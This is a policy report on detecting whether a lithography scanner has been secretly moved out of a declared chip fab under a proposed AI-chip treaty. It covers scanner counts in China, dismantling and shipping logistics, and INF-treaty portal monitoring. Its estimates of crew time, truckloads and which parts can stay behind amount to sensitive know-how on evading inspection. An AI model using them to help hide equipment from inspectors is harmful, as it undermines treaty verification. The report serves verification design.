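# Detecting the Relocation of a Lithography Scanner from a Declared Fab

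## Why an agreement would need to know that a scanner has stayed put

A lithography scanner is the machine in a chip factory, or fab, that prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It sends light through a mask carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, shrinks the image and projects it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The newest machines reflect light off the mask instead of sending it through. The machine is called a scanner because the mask and wafer both move during the exposure. Other machines then develop the coating, etch the pattern into the wafer and lay down new material, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds.

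Very few companies can build scanners, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the most advanced kind. Researchers who want states to limit AI chip production have therefore proposed agreements that would cover the factories and machines as well as the chips. No such agreement is in force. Under one, a state would list its advanced fabs, which would then be called declared fabs, and open them to inspection. Inspectors could count the scanners and record their serial numbers. When they returned a few months later, they would have to infer whether those machines had stayed in place while nobody was watching.

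### Scanner numbers as a ceiling on chip output

Every wafer has to pass through a scanner many times, so scanner time limits how many chips a state can make. Roughly,

$C \le \frac{N \, r \, h \, d}{e}$

where C is the number of chips per year, N the number of scanners good enough for the finest layers, r the wafer exposures each one makes per hour, h the hours it works in a year, d the good chips on a finished wafer, and e the exposures on these scanners that one wafer needs. Real output can fall well below the ceiling, because a scanner with no etching, deposition and measuring equipment around it produces nothing useful. But the ceiling is proportional to N, and inspectors can put into N only the machines they know about. A scanner that leaves a declared fab for an undeclared building drops out of the inspectors' sum and stays in the real one.

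The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group that wants tighter export controls, estimates that a single NXT:1980i, a common ASML scanner, could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year of the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor, given the other equipment needed. The figure comes secondhand from a Russian news report, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), which garbles the group's name, so it should be treated with some caution. But even a much lower figure would matter under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would monitor any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. If the CTS figure were ten times too high and each chip had only a tenth of an H100's computing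 power, one scanner would still account for 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, about sixty times the threshold. The paper proposes stricter rules for the machines than for the chips because AI chips typically last only a few years in use, while the capacity to make them lasts much longer.

The ceiling also holds only if someone outside the country sold and counted every capable scanner. That is becoming less true in China. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin*, industry estimates suggest that Chinese chipmakers will deploy about five immersion scanners from the state-owned firm Aishengna in 2026 and around 20 in 2027, mainly for 28 nm chips, which are far from the leading edge. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's own history to estimate when China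 will make 7 nm-capable machines at commercial scale. Until then, a perfect count of ASML's scanners would very nearly cap what China can print, but afterward it no longer would.

### Four kinds of scanner

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on the numerical aperture (NA) of its optics, which measures how wide a cone of light they gather:

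$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$

R is half the spacing of the tightest repeating lines. The factor k₁ reflects how well the fab runs its process, and it cannot physically go below 0.25 in a single exposure. So λ/NA is a fair way to compare machines, and a smaller value means a machine can print finer lines.

| Type | Wavelength | NA | λ/NA | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 25 nm | Newest and largest machines, for the finest layers of coming chips |
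| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | Standard EUV type, for leading-edge processors |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | Older advanced chips; 7 nm-class chips with repeated exposures |
| Dry DUV | 193 or 248 nm | up to 0.93 | 208 nm or more | Older chips, and the coarser layers of new ones |

EUV stands for extreme ultraviolet and DUV for deep ultraviolet. An immersion scanner keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises its NA above 1.

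Most of today's AI chips depend on EUV scanners. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these chips with versions of a single process, one that relies critically on EUV scanners and probably runs in only two or three plants. If only EUV scanners could make AI chips, an agreement could cover just a small and very conspicuous set of machines.

Immersion scanners can print finer patterns than their single-exposure limit allows. With k₁ at its floor of 0.25, the table gives that limit as about 36 nm, which is too coarse for a 7 nm-class chip ("7 nm" names a generation, not a measured width). A fab can get around the limit by splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a DUV machine needs two to four or more cycles of printing and processing where one EUV exposure would do. The extra cycles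 raise e in the ceiling formula and lower output per scanner. Each part of the pattern must also line up very precisely with the others. This accuracy, called overlay, separates the better immersion machines from the rest. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i.

This is slow and wasteful, but Chinese chipmakers do it because they have little choice. The United States worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to deny China EUV tools, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recounts, though a dispute arose in 2026 over an EUV machine in China. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's DUV fleet to be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei would package into AI accelerators. They are arguing for tighter controls and have a reason to stress the threat, but an inventory that listed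 only EUV scanners would still omit the machines that make China's AI chips.

Advanced fabs also need dry DUV machines, but these are common and do not set the limit on what a fab can print. An agreement that said only "DUV" would cover all of them. Korea JoongAng Daily puts the number of ASML DUV systems of all kinds in China at roughly 1,400.

### The 343 immersion scanners

Perhaps a quarter of those 1,400 are immersion machines. The most detailed count is again from CTS, which the press reported in October 2026. CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026 (as summarised in Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). The total includes 270 NXT:1980i machines, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i; the remaining 45 or so are older. About 90 of the NXT:1980i scanners arrived in 2024 and another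 89 in 2025, at a cost of more than $13 billion over the two years.

Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible and some of the detail questionable. ASML does not publish enough data to reconstruct the yearly numbers. It sold 129 immersion systems worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so if CTS is right, Chinese firms took 70% and 68% of them. Those shares are high, but the 2024 figure agrees with *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US congressional report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which found that most of ASML's immersion systems went to China that year. Two smaller problems are that the three newer models add up to 298, while the article gives 296 advanced scanners, and that ASML has never sold a model called the NXT:1980i (the label probably covers the 1980Di and the 1980Fi). *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives a later figure of about 350 machines in operation,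 which is close, but its author is a pseudonymous lithography engineer who may well be drawing on the same estimate.

Two gaps in the data matter more to an inspector than whether the true number is 330 or 360. First, nobody outside China seems to know how many of the machines are running, and a scanner still in its crates is easier to move than an installed one. Second, the count leaves out scanners that foreign chipmakers imported for their own fabs in China. An agreement would presumably cover every capable machine on the territory, whoever owns it, so its opening inventory would have to be larger than 343.

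Immersion scanners are also easier to move than EUV scanners because they are smaller and lighter and need less equipment around them. They are the type that China has in the hundreds.

### Continuity of knowledge, and gaps in it

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, cannot remeasure every item on every visit. If it can show that nobody has moved, swapped or altered an item since the last check, the earlier result still holds. This requires an unbroken record that a verified item is still the same item, in the same place and condition, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. The agency usually keeps this record with seals and cameras, and Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras. This report is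 about what evidence remains when the seals and cameras lapse.

All three parts of the definition matter for a scanner. Counting scanners from the cleanroom door would not reveal that one had been replaced by another of the same model with a different serial number, or that its projection optics had been moved elsewhere.

An inspection gap is a period in which neither inspectors nor their instruments can observe the declared scanner. A gap can begin without cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because of the COVID-19 pandemic; Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA kept inspecting through the pandemic, but it has had gaps too, most notably in Iran.

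When inspectors return after a gap in monitoring, they have their last good record, whatever they can see now, and some knowledge of how long it would take to relocate a scanner. If dismantling a scanner and getting it out of the building takes longer than the gap lasted, the gap did little harm. But if removal takes only a weekend, inspectors returning after three months have to verify the scanner's location almost from scratch. Most of what follows examines which of these cases is more realistic.

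### Four moves and three questions

"Relocation" covers moves that leave very different traces. The shortest is from one bay to another within the same cleanroom. The scanner is not exposed to outside air or transported by road, and a fab may have a legitimate reason for the move, such as rearranging a production line. The move still interrupts the monitoring record, because a camera pointed at the old bay now shows an empty floor.

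A large site may hold declared and undeclared buildings side by side. A scanner moved between them would go outdoors but not through the gate, so guards checking vehicles at the perimeter would not see it.

Moving a scanner between sites in one country involves trucks, gates and public roads, but no customs check. Some people think this already happens. In congressional testimony, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) claimed that Chinese firms allowed to buy the NXT:1980i for older chips either stockpile the machines or divert them to more advanced lines. Such diversion may not involve transport, however. An immersion scanner that prints 28 nm chips can also print layers of 7 nm chips without being moved, so proof that it has stayed put does not show what it has been printing.

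Existing controls apply only when a scanner crosses a border. Tom's Hardware reports that the Netherlands has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and better machines since September 2023, and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. The Dutch government decides on a licence before the machine leaves the country, and the licensing requirement creates no inspectorate to establish which building in China the machine is in two years later.

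For each of these moves, one can ask whether the scanner can leave, whether it can leave unseen, and whether anyone can make it work at the other end. It can fairly clearly leave. Every scanner reached its fab as cargo, and Tom's Hardware notes that second-hand NXT:1980Di scanners are readily available, which would make little sense if owners could not remove them and buyers could not put them back into service. The other two questions need different evidence, because a state might get a scanner past every camera and then fail to make it print, or reinstall one perfectly after a satellite had photographed the trucks. A move is a concern for a treaty when a state could both hide it and get the scanner working within the same gap in monitoring.

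### What the published proposals say about the machines

Proposals for AI agreements have mostly focused on chips. Baker (2023) is an early exception, sketching a hypothetical treaty under which states would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines in declared fabs and check the building plans for secret rooms. Cameras would monitor machines in transit, and the vehicles would carry GPS devices. Baker uses the sketch to show that nuclear verification methods could carry over to AI, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

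To catch secret fabs, he would watch for construction, monitor equipment suppliers' sales, and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Sales monitoring would catch new machines but miss a scanner that a declared fab bought openly years ago and then sent away. His system also includes permanent monitoring at the gates of advanced fabs, with chipmaking machines among the things to look for. That might catch the scanner leaving, but he does not treat its removal as a separate way to cheat.

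Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and draft treaty text. A technical body would monitor the fabs that make AI chips, and production would stop at any fab it could not monitor. Any sale or transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even inside one member state, would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

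The draft requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and lets inspectors watch, but it sets no such notice period for chipmaking machines. It also does not settle whether a company that moves its own scanner from one of its buildings to another has made a "transfer". The draft defines AI chipmaking equipment by its use, and leaves transfers of other advanced chipmaking equipment between or within member states unrestricted. An NXT:1980i printing 28 nm car chips would therefore seem to be unrestricted until it is used to make AI chips. The draft leaves the definition to be completed in an annex, which could fix this by listing scanners by model.

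*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the newest survey, sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the proposals include a register of where chips are, three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. The survey has no category for a register of that equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is tolerable for now, because a covert fab able to make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. They suggest tracking the equipment alongside the chips to strengthen controls later, when smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous and smaller fabs become worth hiding.

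That judgement depends partly on how hard it is to equip a covert fab with scanners from a declared one. Baker's appendix on chip accounts, the draft treaty's articles on chips and chip production, and Koopmanschap and Barten's discussion of fab controls contain no estimate of the time, people or transport needed to move a scanner.

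## Dismantling and crating a scanner

ASML routinely takes scanners apart. According to DHL's *Focus on the details*, the company assembles and tests each new machine at its Dutch headquarters, then partly dismantles it for shipping. It also relocates machines for their owners, following standard sequences and procedures, according to ASML's *Customer support* page. The trade body SEMI (2004) sells a general guide to packing, transporting and relocating chipmaking equipment.

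The first half of such a move, known in the trade as de-installation, consists of shutting the scanner down, disconnecting it, dismantling it and packing it for transport. ASML does not appear to publish its procedure, but most of the order follows from how the machines are built. Technicians have to remove gases and liquids before opening any pipe, and secure moving parts before lifting them.

### Shutdown, purging and hazardous materials

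The fab first sends the scanner's wafers to other machines, and the crew copies the scanner's settings. Each scanner has its own calibration data, measured on its own lens and stages (the moving tables that carry the wafer and the mask). A crew that loses this data must take more measurements at the new site. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN AT:1100*, a listing on a marketplace for used chip equipment, is for an old dry scanner with no hard disk. A state moving its own machine would presumably take the disk along.

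An EUV scanner is slow to open because its mask, mirrors and wafer all sit in vacuum, since air absorbs EUV light. The chambers contain a little hydrogen, which helps keep the mirrors clean. The crew stops the stream of molten tin droplets that produces the light, lets the tin cool and pumps out the hydrogen, which is flammable. It then slowly refills the chambers with nitrogen or clean dry air. Refilling them faster would stir up particles, and a dirty mirror could cause a delay far longer than the time saved. The crew also has to remove waste tin from the light source.

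An immersion scanner doesn't operate in a vacuum, and its main hazard during dismantling is the laser, which runs on a gas mixture containing toxic, corrosive fluorine. The crew passes the gas through a chemical trap and flushes the laser with an inert gas. CAE Online's *Used ASML XT 1250 #9191912 for sale*, a listing for a dry scanner that also uses 193 nm light, includes a fluorine trap among the laser's service parts. The crew then drains the ultrapure water from under the lens and the cooling water from the rest of the machine, and dries the pipes, because leftover water can stain a lens or freeze during winter transport.

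Fabs handle hydrogen and fluorine every day, so none of this calls for rare skills. It mostly takes patience.

### Disconnecting the utilities

A scanner extends well beyond the unit in the cleanroom. Its pumps, power units and gas equipment stand in the subfab, the floor below, as does the laser in many fabs. Engineers Ireland's *Intel's eagle has landed* reports about 700 connection points for the electrical, mechanical, chemical and gas supplies of one low-NA EUV scanner. The machine spans four levels of the factory and has 3,000 cables and more than a mile of hose.

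At each connection, technicians have to isolate the line, drain or vent it, disconnect it, cap both ends and label them for reassembly. If this takes two people an hour on average, 700 connections need 1,400 person-hours, or seven days for 20 people working ten-hour shifts. The hour is a guess, but any plausible value gives a total of days to weeks.

An immersion scanner has less to disconnect than an EUV scanner, though nobody seems to have published a count. In Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi* listing, the equipment around the scanner is a laser, a 135 kVA power unit, a gas purifier and a filter cabinet. There are no vacuum pumps, no hydrogen supply and no tin.

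### Locking the stages and separating the modules

Next the crew locks the moving parts. In use, the stages glide on magnetic fields or a cushion of air, and soft mounts isolate the lens from floor vibrations. With the power off, a bump in the road can slide one stage into another, so the crew bolts transport brackets between the stages and the frame. The crew also clamps the soft mounts.

The machine then comes apart into modules, each of which travels as one piece. ASML slides published by EUV Litho divide a High-NA scanner into four main modules, which handle the mask, the optics, the wafer and the light source. The scanner shares five of its eight main parts with the low-NA type. ASML expects people to work at the joints between modules. Its design guidelines for reconditioning, printed in the Dutch engineering journal Mikroniek (2023), call for easy access to fasteners and easy removal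 with standard ASML tooling. Access to that tooling matters to anyone trying to dismantle a scanner without ASML.

A scanner's modules can also travel separately, so they don't have to leave a fab on the same day or by the same route. For Intel's first High-NA scanner, ASML sent tested modules directly from their factories to Oregon and skipped the usual assembly in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*. The light source came from San Diego and the top module from Connecticut. In June 2024, ASML shipped a mask stage by sea as a trial (APM Terminals, 2024).

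A crew most needs to keep the projection optics whole, because opening them in a fab would very likely ruin them. The German firm ZEISS builds and aligns these optics. According to ZEISS, the entire optical system of a low-NA scanner, including the illumination optics, weighs about 3.5 tonnes and is 1.5 m tall, so a single truck could carry it. For High-NA, ZEISS lists the projection optics alone at 12 tonnes and the illumination system at more than six.

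### Lifting, packing and the way out

Moving an EUV scanner's modules requires cranes. Engineers Ireland reports that Intel raised the standard ceiling height at its Irish fab by 10 feet (3 m) to make room for cranes above the cleanroom that lower the modules onto the scanner's pedestal. The cranes can presumably also lift the modules off. So a declared fab with a working EUV scanner probably already has the largest piece of lifting equipment needed to remove it, though it may not have the slings and lifting frames that fit each module.

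Riggers can move heavy modules across the cleanroom floor on air casters, platforms that float on a thin film of compressed air and so cause little vibration. Rigotec's *Transport and Support in Installing ASML Machines* describes a project at Intel's Irish site in which the rigging firm used specially adapted air casters and 70 to 80 staff over 60 months. Those staff served a whole fab under construction, so their number does not indicate how large a crew one scanner needs.

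Packing starts inside the cleanroom. The crew wipes down each module, seals it in clean film or foil with a drying agent, and fixes it to a rigid transport frame with shock-absorbing mounts. Wooden crates shed dust, so they must stay outside. The materials are easy to buy. Nefab's supplier page, *Packaging solutions that protect your semiconductor equipment and components*, lists bags, foils and drying agents, as well as packing at the customer's site.

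The frames may be harder to obtain. ASML aims to get back and reuse at least 80% of the transport materials from each installation or relocation, so the frames that came with a scanner have probably left the fab long ago. Someone would have to bring in a set or build copies before the first module could safely leave.

*Precision, climate-controlled shipping*, a case study by the freight firm Kuehne+Nagel, illustrates the care involved. A system for etching photomasks travelled from Austin to Taiwan in 26 oversized, top-heavy crates, which Kuehne+Nagel had to protect from tilting, shocks and changes in temperature and humidity. The firm used trucks with air suspension, monitored the temperature in real time, and checked and photographed the crates at handovers. Shippers of such cargo usually also attach small recorders that log shocks and tilt, so the receiving crew knows which modules to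 check first.

Scanner modules need tighter climate control than this on a long journey. The container maker VRR supplies ASML with insulated boxes for air freight. VRR's *RZX Container* describes one with its own refrigeration system for use outside the aircraft. A larger model, the RZA, travels with a companion unit that heats or cools it. According to VRR (2022), this keeps the temperature constant when the air outside is between −25°C and 45°C. The RZA went through two years of mock-ups and tests, and VRR needed approval from the European and American aviation regulators. A move by road needs no such approval, and an insulated trailer with a heater might well be enough for a drive of a few hours.

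The wrapped modules leave by the route they came in, through an equipment airlock and along a floor strong enough to bear them, then by freight lift or hoist to the loading dock. If the fab has since put other machines along this route, clearing them could add days. The drive laser and pumps of an EUV scanner leave separately from the lower floors.

None of these steps has a published duration. An ASML spokesperson said the first High-NA scanner took 250 engineers and six months to install, the Taipei Times reported, but most of that time probably went into assembly and adjustment that a removal doesn't need. Judging from the work involved, an experienced crew might need three to six weeks to remove a low-NA EUV scanner from a building, and one or two weeks for an immersion scanner. These are guesses, and a crew doing it for the first time would take longer.

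### What a whole scanner weighs, and how many trucks it fills

The best figures come from Intel. Its short piece *EUV* covers low-NA EUV, and its press release announcing the assembly of its first High-NA machine covers High-NA. The immersion row is an estimate, explained later.

| Type | Total weight | Crates or containers | Trucks | Aircraft | Largest piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
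| Low-NA EUV | About 180 tonnes | 40 freight containers | 20; more than 35 in one case | Three Boeing 747s; four in one case | Up to 15 tonnes; container about 5.0 × 3.2 × 2.8 m |
| High-NA EUV | More than 150 tonnes | More than 250 crates in 43 containers | 20 | Several | Perhaps 35 tonnes; container more than 7 m long and 3 m wide |
| Immersion DUV (estimate) | 25–45 tonnes | 6–10 containers | 3–9 | One 747, partly full | Perhaps 10–20 tonnes |
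| Dry DUV (AT:1250, built 2003) | 19 tonnes | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published; whole machine 3.1 m high |

The higher counts for low-NA EUV come from Engineers Ireland and refer to a scanner that Intel moved from Oregon to Ireland. They are the closest thing to a measurement of the case that concerns an inspector, where a used machine leaves one fab for another. It is unclear why this scanner filled so many more trucks than a new one. It may have travelled with auxiliary equipment that usually comes from other suppliers, or the trucks may have been smaller.

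The 15-tonne figure for the heaviest piece also comes from Engineers Ireland and probably includes the packing. Cargo Guide International's *Non base sized thermal certified ULD lower deck* lists the RZX container at 16.4 tonnes fully loaded, with at most 13.9 tonnes of cargo. If the heaviest module travelled in an RZX, the module itself weighed less than 14 tonnes. The newest low-NA model shares its bottom module with High-NA, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page, so it may have heavier pieces.

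The 35-tonne figure for High-NA is inferred from VRR's remark that the RZA can carry the weight of three London double-decker buses, assuming each bus weighs about 12 tonnes. VRR doesn't name the machine it built the RZA for, but the date and size fit High-NA.

Where ASML divides its machines depends more on the aircraft that carry them than on anything in the fab. Raaijmakers writes in *Doing nothing is not an option* that ASML's engineers begin a new design by asking how to transport it. A state moving a scanner by road would not need to fit it into an aircraft, so it could in principle leave some sections joined and send fewer, larger pieces. In practice it would probably separate the scanner at the standard joints, because the frames and procedures fit them.

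### Why the published counts differ

The sources disagree mostly because they count different units. Intel's single shipment had 250 crates, packed in 43 containers (about six in each) and carried on 20 trucks (about two containers each). *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (Sterling, 2023) reports 250 crates "including 13 large containers", where "container" presumably means only the biggest boxes. Tom's Hardware gives 350 crates, but its other numbers match Intel's, so the 350 is probably an error.

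In air freight, a "container" can be any box built to lock into an aircraft's floor, not just the steel box used on container ships, and sizes vary widely. Boeing's *Pallets and containers* (2012) lists the LD-1 at 5 cubic metres and the RZX at about 40. An RZX takes up two pallet positions on the main deck, and a 747-8F has 34 such positions, according to Boeing's *747-8F freighter* (2018). Forty containers of this size would need 80 of the 102 positions in three aircraft. Three 747s can lift about twice the weight of a low-NA scanner, so the number of flights probably depends on space rather than weight.

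Intel gives the weight of the low-NA scanner as "nearly 200 tons" and describes the High-NA scanner as "165-ton". These are US tons of 907 kg, so the weights are about 180 and 150 tonnes. The two totals almost certainly cover different things, because the High-NA scanner is larger and its projection optics weigh seven times as much, yet its listed weight is lower.

Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus is first Japanese company to install ASML's cutting-edge EUV machine* widens the gap with a third figure. Citing Nikkei, it puts the newest low-NA model at 71 tonnes and 3.4 m tall. That weight may cover only the part in the cleanroom and not the equipment on other floors. The drive laser alone weighs around 17 tonnes once assembled on site, according to *EUV complexity*, by its manufacturer, Trumpf. Packing could explain much of the rest of the gap. An empty RZX weighs 2.6 tonnes, so 40 of them would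 add about 100 tonnes, although many of the 40 containers were surely smaller. An inspector judging whether a load could be a scanner should therefore rely on the sizes of the pieces rather than on any published total.

### How much smaller an immersion move is

No total weight or crate count for an immersion scanner appears to be public. Neither Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* listing nor ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page gives these figures, though these are probably the models China has bought in the greatest numbers.

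The nearest real weight figure is for a dry scanner built in 2003 and offered for sale by the German chipmaker Infineon. *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm*, Infineon's listing, gives a weight of 18,850 kg and a height of 3.1 m, but doesn't specify whether the laser is included. An immersion scanner has a larger lens and a water system, and the NXT models also have faster stages. If these differences bring the scanner to 20–30 tonnes, and the laser, cabinets, frames and crates add 5–15 tonnes, the whole load weighs 25–45 tonnes.

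The low-NA figures give a rough conversion from weight to truckloads. If 180 tonnes filled 20 trucks, each carried 9 tonnes on average; if they filled 35, each carried about 5. At those rates, an immersion scanner needs three to nine trucks. At 4.5 tonnes per container, it fills six to ten containers, which would take up 12 to 20 of a 747's 34 main-deck positions if all were as large as an RZX. The load is therefore between a seventh and a quarter of a low-NA EUV scanner's. Even if this estimate were off by half in either direction, the immersion scanner's load would still be much smaller.

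The largest piece is harder to estimate. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1900Gi* listing, for an older immersion model, itemises a main body, a laser and several cabinets, which suggests that much of the scanner stays together. But a 747's main deck takes cargo only about 3 m high, so a machine as tall as Infineon's would need something removed from its top to fly. It could travel upright on a low trailer without this, which is the main reason the range for the largest piece runs as high as 20 tonnes.

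### Parts that can stay behind

A state can leave a DUV scanner's laser behind if it has a compatible one at the destination. The laser is a separate unit, joined to the main body by a beam tube, and it wears out and gets replaced anyway. The AT:1100 on Moov came without its laser, and the seller of the XT:1900Gi warns that its laser has reached the end of its life. Leaving the laser behind is much harder with an EUV scanner, whose drive laser is a 17-tonne machine from a specialist supplier.

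The track can stay behind too. This machine sits beside the scanner, coats wafers with light-sensitive resist and develops them after exposure. Fabs buy tracks separately from scanners, so a new building could already have one. A company that moves both may still ship them at different times. *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, a forum post by Chen, reports that Intel's track left some months before the scanner. Power units, gas purifiers and filter cabinets are also easier to replace than to hide.

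If all this is left in place, only the main body of an immersion scanner has to be moved. It could weigh as little as 20 tonnes and fit on three or four trucks. The old bay would also still look partly occupied, so a track in the cleanroom and a laser in the subfab don't show that the scanner they served is still there.

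## Seeing a scanner leave: gates, roads and freight records

Three or four trucks are easy to overlook, but they have to use routes that other people use. A departing scanner leaves through a loading dock and a site gate, then travels on public roads. If it goes abroad, it also passes through an airport or port and customs in both countries.

| Point | What shows | Who can see it | What it could pass for |
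| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loading dock | Wrapped modules, transport frames, lifting gear | Fab staff; inspectors or their cameras | Any other tool leaving for repair, sale or another fab |
| Site gate | Loaded trucks, some with air suspension | Guards; a treaty post outside | Waste, returned equipment, builders' machinery |
| Public road | Closed or extra-wide trailers, perhaps an escort | Police, toll operators, passers-by, satellites | Any industrial freight |
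| Airport or port | Large climate-controlled containers | Handlers, airlines, freight forwarders | Other chip tools, medicines, aircraft parts |
| Customs | Declared contents, weight, value, sender and receiver | Customs officers in both countries | Any legal export of factory equipment |

Most of the people in the third column work for the fab or answer to the state under suspicion. If the scanner stays in the country, foreign airlines and customs officers won't handle it. The remaining sources are inspectors, satellites and the occasional person willing to talk.

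### Ordinary traffic at a fab

A reliable truck count for a large working fab is hard to find, though the fab's operator clearly has one. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes an environmental assessment of Intel's Arizona site that models emissions from truck deliveries, including deliveries of chipmaking equipment. An agreement could require declared fabs to hand over the same delivery data.

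Our working guess is that 100 trucks leave a large site each day, or 700 a week. Most leave empty after a delivery. Finished wafers weigh very little, so the heavy outgoing loads are mainly chemical waste, scrap, gas equipment going back for refilling, and tools going elsewhere. An inspector at the gate who can tell a full truck from an empty one can therefore ignore much of the traffic.

A scanner's departure is harder to detect while a fab is expanding. A fab contains thousands of tools, according to Patel's SemiAnalysis article *Is Intel Shipping Tools Out Of US Fabs So They Can Abuse* (2022). If 2,000 tools arrived over a year and each filled two trucks, the site would receive about 16 truckloads every working day. The packaging from these deliveries then goes back out. ASML wants its transport frames returned, so a large scanner container leaving a fab may be empty. Full and empty containers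 look the same from outside, but their weights can differ by more than ten tonnes.

Tools also leave fabs for good reasons. In January 2022, Intel announced that the first tool, a resist track, had arrived at its new Irish fab. Patel pointed out that it had come from Intel's Oregon site and not from its maker, Tokyo Electron, even though Intel was about to receive at least two more of the same model in the United States. He wondered whether Intel was clearing space to claim subsidies on new purchases. Intel answered that for years it had moved tools from development in Oregon to production elsewhere, and that it also shipped tools back. Patel eventually agreed that subsidies had nothing to do with the move.

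This does not prove that outsiders notice when a fab tool moves, because the outsiders started from Intel's own press release. SemiAnalysis did confirm the other deliveries independently, which suggests that people in the supply chain will talk to a research firm about a commercial matter. They would probably say less about a secret government operation. Patel's first explanation of the move was also wrong, even though the tool, the origin and the destination were all known.

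### The posts at Votkinsk and Magna

An inspector at the gate has a better chance of seeing a scanner leave. Portal monitoring is the permanent inspection of everything above a set size that leaves a site through its gates. Its fullest precedent comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From July 1988, American inspectors watched a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both posts closed on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*.

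Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history, gives the main difference. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 m long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage of 3.07 m. The inspectors had to check this from outside the plant because they had no right to enter it.

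That restriction makes the precedent more useful for an inspection gap. A state that shut inspectors out of its cleanrooms, whether over trade secrets or a pandemic, might still tolerate a post outside the fence. Inspectors there could show that nothing big enough to be a scanner module had left, though not what happened to the scanner indoors. If the state also expelled the gate inspectors, this evidence would stop that day.

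The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, worked by elimination:

1. Each plant had one main portal for large loads and no more than two other exits, which sensors watched.
2. The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile, or its longest stage, before the shipment reached the portal.
3. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.
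4. If a vehicle passed both tests, they looked inside for a container or covered object of sufficient size. If they found one, the host had to demonstrate that it was not a banned missile.
5. If the host declared a missile of a permitted type, inspectors could measure its canister and scan the contents. They could also look inside a canister eight times a year.

The protocol also barred aircraft from landing inside the perimeter except in emergencies. Such a rule could make sense for a fab, because the largest Russian transport helicopter can lift about 20 tonnes.

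At Magna, the size threshold for inspection was the first stage of a Pershing II missile, 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter. The two governments cut the length to 3.25 m in December 1989. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. Soviet inspectors observed every vehicle that left and checked the large loads with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The treaty allowed them an imaging machine, but they never installed one. The Americans decided against scales at Votkinsk.

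Each side could keep 30 inspectors at its post. At Votkinsk, up to 23 of the 30 were contractors, including technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks. In the first weeks, four people at a time watched the portal around the clock. Staffing 20 chip factories the same way would take 600 people. Automatic scales and cameras could reduce that number a good deal today, but someone would still have to be there to open a crate.

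### What went wrong at Votkinsk

The Americans had planned to X-ray every railcar that left Votkinsk with a missile, using a machine called CargoScan. They did not start using it until March 1990, about 20 months after the post opened. The technology was complicated and the two governments took a long time to agree on the details, according to The Moscow Times (2015). Opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify such agreements.

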